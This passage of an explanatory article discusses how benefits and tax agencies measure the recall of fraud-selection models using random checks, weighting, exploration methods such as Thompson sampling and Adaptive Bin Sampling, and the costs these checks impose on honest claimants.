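The total is 1,742, and estimated recall is again 15%. If the agency scaled up the 33 finds in 1,000 checks without using the weights, it would estimate 3,267 missed claims, nearly twice the true number.

The general rule is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

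estimated number of wrong claims = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the wrong claims found

Developers can use the same weights when they train the next model, so that low-scoring claims count for as much as they do in the whole caseload.

Here the stratified sample finds almost twice as many wrong claims as a simple random sample, but the margin of error shrinks by only about 10% because each wrong claim found in the low band adds 160 to the estimate. Farahat had the same problem when auditing a language model's labels for job postings. Most of the uncertainty came from the largest group of unflagged postings, where one sampled posting could represent 300.

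Weighting can't correct data in which some claims had no chance of selection, because it divides by each claim's chance of selection, which for those claims is zero. The agency therefore has to give every claim some chance of being checked before selecting any, and record that chance.

### Reviewers who don't know which cases are random

Reviewers may check a claim less carefully if they know it was picked at random. Suppose they recognise nine in ten wrong claims among those flagged but only six in ten among those picked at random. They would record 270 wrong flagged claims and about 10 wrong claims in the random sample of 1,000, and the agency would estimate recall at 21% instead of 15%.

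If reviewers missed one in ten wrong claims in both groups, the estimate would still be 15%, because the two shortfalls cancel out, although the agency would underestimate the total number of wrong claims. For measuring recall, reviewing both groups in the same way matters more than catching every error. Agencies can do this by putting random claims in the same queue as flagged ones, in the same format and without a score, as the DWP does with its control sample for advances.

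In Farahat's audit, two readers used a written rule to decide which jobs were remote, in both flagged and unflagged postings, without seeing the salary. When a person could see the salary, the decisions varied with pay about three times as steeply as in the blind reading. Farahat calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive. A benefits agency could similarly hide a claimant's nationality or past investigations from reviewers who don't need them to decide the claim.

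### The UK's yearly random review

The DWP has reviewed random samples of benefit claims since 1995. For 2024–25 it sampled about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of all claims for the benefits it measured that year, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* (2025). The next year's sample of 13,043 included 3,998 Universal Credit claims.

Staff first compare the claimant's records in different government systems. They then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, for half an hour to two hours, and ask for evidence such as bank statements and a tenancy agreement. If they suspect fraud, a trained investigator takes over. To scale up the results, the department uses inverse-probability weighting, which it calls grossing. If it samples 100 claims out of 1,000, each one counts as 10.

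The review finds errors that a fraud model wouldn't be designed to detect. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that 7 in 100 Disability Living Allowance claims were underpaid in 2025–26 and 2 in 100 were overpaid. For the State Pension, the figures were 5 and 2. The DWP also uses the reviews to estimate how much money claimants go without because of their own mistakes.

On its own, the sample shows only the base rate of incorrect claims for a benefit. By running a model on the sampled claims, the department could also measure the model's recall, which is the share of incorrect claims it flags. About 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims were incorrect in 2025–26, so the sample contained roughly 960 incorrect ones. If a model would have flagged 38 of them, its recall would be about 4%, with an interval of 3% to 5%. This would need no extra reviews, and the department could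 test a model before using it on anyone.

The sample omits some claims, which matters for such a test. The DWP dropped 426 Universal Credit claims because of recent or planned activity on them, which can include a review by another part of the department. A selection model may already have flagged these claims, so leaving them out would make its recall look too low. The sample also excludes advances, because it covers only claims in payment. The department estimates fraud and error in advances at £20 million to £90 million for 2025–26, a range too wide to judge a model by.

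Small groups are also hard to study because the sample includes few of their members. If a group makes up 1% of Universal Credit claimants, the sample contains about 40 of them. Even a two-hour interview misses some errors, such as cash earnings that never reach a bank account. The department also doesn't review the extra amount that about 2 million households get because illness or disability limits their ability to work.

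When claimants never take part in the review, the department initially assumes fraud. It drops that assumption if they claim again within four months, with the same circumstances and for a similar amount, and keeps it if their circumstances have changed. If they don't claim again and nobody had suspected them beforehand, the department calls the case inconclusive and leaves it out of the estimates. The label depends on what claimants do after losing their benefit, so anyone who trained a model on the sample would need to know which cases got their label this way.

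### Learning during everyday selection

As part of its daily work, an agency can pick some claims to check in order to learn from them, instead of running a separate yearly survey. Computer scientists call this exploration.

The simplest method is a random reserve, in which the agency sets aside some of its checks for randomly chosen unflagged claims. Suppose the agency in the example reserves 100 of its 1,000 checks. It no longer checks the 100 lowest-scoring flagged claims, of which about 23 are wrong, and it finds about 2 wrong claims in the reserve. The number of wrong claims it finds falls from 300 to 279. This loss is modest because the flagged claims it skips are the ones least likely to be wrong. But 100 checks a year are very few to learn from, and the agency would need ten years to collect the sample of 1,000 described above.

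Uncertainty sampling selects the claims whose predictions are least certain. If that means scores near 50%, the agency would pick claims in the top band, where 40% are wrong and which it checks anyway. A better version trains many models on different parts of the data and selects claims for which their predictions differ. Even this can miss errors in a group the agency has never checked. In the earlier example of an agency that had never checked anyone over 60, models built from decision trees might all apply the 3% error rate for 60-year-olds to everyone older, so their predictions would be similar but wrong.

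Bandit methods are named after slot machines, where a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. With one such method, Thompson sampling, the agency randomly draws a plausible error rate for each group, based on the results so far, and checks the group with the highest draw. In the example where early checks found 12% of group A's cases and 8% of group B's wrong, group B would at first have the higher draw about one time in five, so the agency would keep checking it and gradually correct the estimate. Revelas and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with their own strategy, which draws claims in proportion to each claim's score. Their simulations suggest that Thompson sampling can learn slowly where fraud is rare, as it is in most of a benefits caseload.

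### Tax audits that raise revenue and measure error

The IRS uses random audits to train one of its main selection models and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It uses operational audits to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) examines whether one set of audits could both estimate unpaid tax and recover money.

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

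1. A model predicts how much tax each return underpays. The agency may audit a few of the highest predictions outright.
2. A formula stretches or flattens the remaining predictions. Stretching them favours high-risk returns, and flattening them brings the selection closer to a simple lottery.
3. The method sorts the returns into bins with similar values.
4. It draws a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then draws a return at random from within that bin.
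5. The agency estimates total underpayment by weighting each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. For each year, the algorithm selected 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the audit results a year late, as a real agency would. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. The table shows their main results. "Bias" is the average error in the estimate of average underpayment, and "spread" is the estimate's standard deviation. The fifth column, which is not in the paper, combines the two to approximate the typical error of a single estimate.

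| How returns are selected | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Typical error | Audits with little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random tenth | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% | 38.3% |
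| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling raised more than three times as much as random audits and gave an estimate with almost no bias. The revenue differences among the first four rows are within the margin of error, so using the method loses little revenue.

Adaptive Bin Sampling is less impressive at estimation. A single estimate would typically be off by 25% or more, compared with 15% for random audits and 10% for the plain random reserve, which uses the model to estimate the total. Henderson and colleagues reject model-based estimates for many public uses because they are not guaranteed to be unbiased, and US agencies have had legal duties to produce statistically valid figures. They are right that a bias can persist from year to year while random error averages out. But an agency that needs one accurate estimate this year might reasonably prefer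 the plain random reserve. Using only the random tenth for the estimate would in theory remove the bias, but the spread would rise to 37.4%.

Selecting the returns with the highest predictions raised the most money, though this may be due more to the test conditions than to the strategy. The returns came from a random sample and differed a lot from year to year, so even this greedy algorithm saw a varied mix. Henderson and colleagues warn that this natural exploration may not be enough in a larger population. The algorithm could also audit about one return in twenty, a far higher share than the IRS can. The researchers write that the IRS was incorporating this and related research into its selection methods, but the results in the table come from replaying old audits.

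The tests also included an optimistic method, which raises a return's score when the model's decision trees give different predictions for it. This method selected more people with high incomes for audit than the greedy method did, but didn't bring in more money. The predictions differed most for the rich, perhaps partly because their tax affairs are hard to predict however many the IRS audits. An agency that explores wherever its model's predictions are uncertain could therefore keep checking the same people and learn very little.

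### A limit on fruitless checks

Keswani and colleagues proposed a way to explore unflagged cases while keeping the hit rate above a fixed level. They developed it for lending, but it can be used wherever the decision-maker sees outcomes for selected cases.

It divides cases into familiar kinds, for which there are enough past outcomes, and unfamiliar ones. For the familiar kinds, it trains a model and selects as usual. It then adds some unfamiliar cases, each of which has at least a small chance of selection. The number it may add is

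unfamiliar cases = familiar cases selected × (α − α₀) ÷ (1 − α)

where α is the largest share of fruitless selections that the agency will accept overall, and α₀ is the share it accepts among familiar cases. The formula assumes the worst, namely that every unfamiliar case turns out to be fruitless.

In the 100,000-claim example, 70% of checks find nothing. If the agency will accept 75%, it can check 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2 unfamiliar claims for each familiar one. Out of 1,000 checks, 833 then go to familiar claims and find 250 errors, and 167 go to unfamiliar claims. Even if none of the unfamiliar claims is wrong, 25% of all checks find an error. As the agency collects outcomes, unfamiliar kinds of claim become familiar, and the model can take over choosing which of them to check.

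Keswani and colleagues prove that, with enough cases in each round, the method stays within the limit and approaches the best model the limit allows. The number of cases needed depends on the number of possible combinations of features, which is enormous for a real benefits model unless developers group similar claims.

They tested it on census data for about 251,000 Californians, using income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repaying a loan. In the version with fairness rules, the method earned $74,100 a round, compared with $71,100 for a model that retrained on its own selections without exploring and $75,700 for an ideal model trained on random data. The gap in recall between Black and white applicants was 6 percentage points with exploration and 11 without. All these differences are small compared with their standard errors. On a smaller German credit dataset, exploring made almost no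 difference to earnings. The evidence supports the claim that limited exploration costs little, but it is weaker on how much an agency gains from it.

### Methods that need no new checks

Some researchers try to learn about unexamined cases from the data an agency already has. The most popular approach uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose two caseworkers are each randomly assigned 10,000 claims, and the first chooses to open 2,000 while the second opens 500. A model then scores the first caseworker's 2,000 claims and keeps the 500 with the highest scores. If 150 of those are wrong, and only 100 of the second caseworker's 500 are, the model chose better than the second caseworker. This method is called contraction. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes its use in bail decisions, where results suggested that algorithms could outperform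 some judges.

The key assumption is that claims go to caseworkers at random, so that both get the same mix. The caseworkers must also differ only in how many claims they open. If one records errors more readily, like Chicago's strict inspectors, strictness will look like good selection. The comparison covers only claims that the first caseworker opened.

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull use differences between judges to estimate the average risk of all defendants of each race, including those whom the judges detained. They extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. Suppose benefits caseworkers who open 10% of their claims find 12% of those wrong, those who open 20% find 11%, and those who open 30% find 10%. A straight line through these points implies that a caseworker who opened every claim would find 3% wrong. This method also assumes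 that the trend continues beyond the data. In bail, the data can come close to 100%, because lenient judges release most defendants. In this example they stop at 30%, so a slightly curved line would give a very different answer.

Neither method works when a single model selects every case with one cut-off, because there are no lenient and strict selectors to compare. But offices with different staffing might use different cut-offs. If one office checks the top 1% and another the top 3%, and claims go to them at random, the second office's results show what the first one misses between the two cut-offs, though neither office would learn anything about the other 97%.

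Expert agreement is another possible source of information. De-Arteaga and colleagues added reports from the child-maltreatment hotline data to the training data as negatives if they estimated that call workers had less than a 5% chance of investigating them. This assumes that experts are right when they consistently dismiss a kind of case. The researchers then used inverse-probability weights for the remaining cases. The approach made little difference on the real data but helped a lot in the partly simulated version.

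The assumption fails if experts share a false belief, such as that pensioners never make mistakes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version of the method in simulations that included selective labels. The method did best in every scenario except the one designed to make it fail. It also fails when a model makes all the selections. A model with a fixed cut-off is perfectly consistent, so all 99,000 unflagged claims would enter the training data as "no fraud", even though nobody had opened them.

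Knowledge from outside the data can also fill part of the gap. For medical tests, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson fix the overall prevalence of the disease at a known value and assume that doctors deviate from risk-based testing only in limited ways. Knowing the prevalence still helps when a model selects every case. If the agency knows that 2% of claims are wrong, it can work out that the model missed 1,700, though not which ones. But in benefits, a trustworthy base rate usually comes from a random sample, so someone still has to do random checks. The assumption about how cases are selected adds nothing when a model selects them, because the agency already knows exactly how the model chose.

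A more cautious option is to give a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to bound a model's performance when unrecorded facts influenced who was selected. In the earlier example, neighbours reported 50 of 1,000 identical claims, and 20 of the reported claims were wrong. If the agency assumes only that unreported claims are wrong at most as often as reported ones, and at least one-twentieth as often, then between 39 and 400 of the 1,000 are wrong. The true number was 39, so the range is correct but too wide to be much use. When a model selects claims using a cut-off, even a range requires guessing how claims below the cut-off compare with those above it, because the two groups differ. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* also gets only partial answers when the decision-maker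 saw information that is missing from the data.

When a model makes every selection, none of these methods can replace random checks. They are more useful for studying a period when people still chose the cases.

### Whom random checks burden, and what they cost

Random checks fall mostly on honest people. Of the 1,000 claimants in the random sample, 983 have correct claims, compared with 700 of the 1,000 the model flagged. The DWP's interview is compulsory, and a claimant who doesn't take part loses the benefit. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers who have done nothing wrong can find an audit unfair, and that such audits may make people less compliant afterwards.

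One reply is that a lottery spreads the burden evenly. Each unflagged claimant in the example has a 1% chance of a check, whatever their age or nationality, whereas a model may pick the same honest people year after year. The 700 honest claimants whom the model flagged had done nothing to deserve a check either, but they resembled people who had made mistakes. Without random checks, the agency can't find out whether it is directing too many of its checks at such people.

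Cost is a stronger objection, because random checks find few wrong claims. If the agency spent the £310,000 on the next 1,000 claims on the model's list, it would find at least 58 wrong ones instead of 17. Thorough reviews also take more staff time than £310 would pay for. The DWP needs the equivalent of about 151 full-time staff to produce its yearly statistics, or one for every 86 claims reviewed, while an agent in Targeted Case Review completes about one review a day.

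Random checks are meant to provide information, so their value depends on whether the agency would act on the result, not on how much they find per pound spent. If the agency would change the model, the cut-off or the rules after learning that recall is 11% rather than 25%, £310,000 may be cheap for a system that directs far larger sums. An agency that would change nothing has no good reason to put 983 honest people through a review.

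An agency can also make the checks lighter. It could match random claims against payroll or bank data before contacting anyone, keep paying during the review, and ask only for documents that it can't get elsewhere. But a check that uses only the agency's records tends to miss errors that don't appear in them. Until 2021–22, the DWP reviewed a sample of State Pensions using only its own records. When it began to contact pensioners as well, it identified new types of error, and it warns against comparing estimates from before and after the change.

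A compromise is to check in two stages. Suppose a light check of the 1,000 random claims finds discrepancies in 60, including 12 of the 17 wrong ones. The agency then fully reviews those 60 and a random tenth of the other 940, counting each error in that tenth ten times. It makes 154 full reviews instead of 1,000, so most of the honest claimants never hear from it. The margin of error is roughly double that of fully reviewing all 1,000, but about a quarter smaller than if the agency had fully reviewed 154 claims picked at random.

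Random selection doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong in both group A and group B, but reviewers also wrongly record errors in 1% of group A's correct claims. Even in a perfectly random sample, the recorded error rate would be about 3% in group A and 2% in group B. A model trained on that sample would direct more checks to group A, and a larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain.

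Agencies can catch reviewers' mistakes by having a second official review some of the same claims without knowing the first result. The DWP sends every case with an error to another officer for confirmation. This can catch errors that the first reviewer recorded wrongly but not errors that the reviewer missed, just as reviewing only flagged claims misses errors in the unflagged ones. The National Audit Office rechecks a random selection from the sample, which can catch both kinds of mistake.
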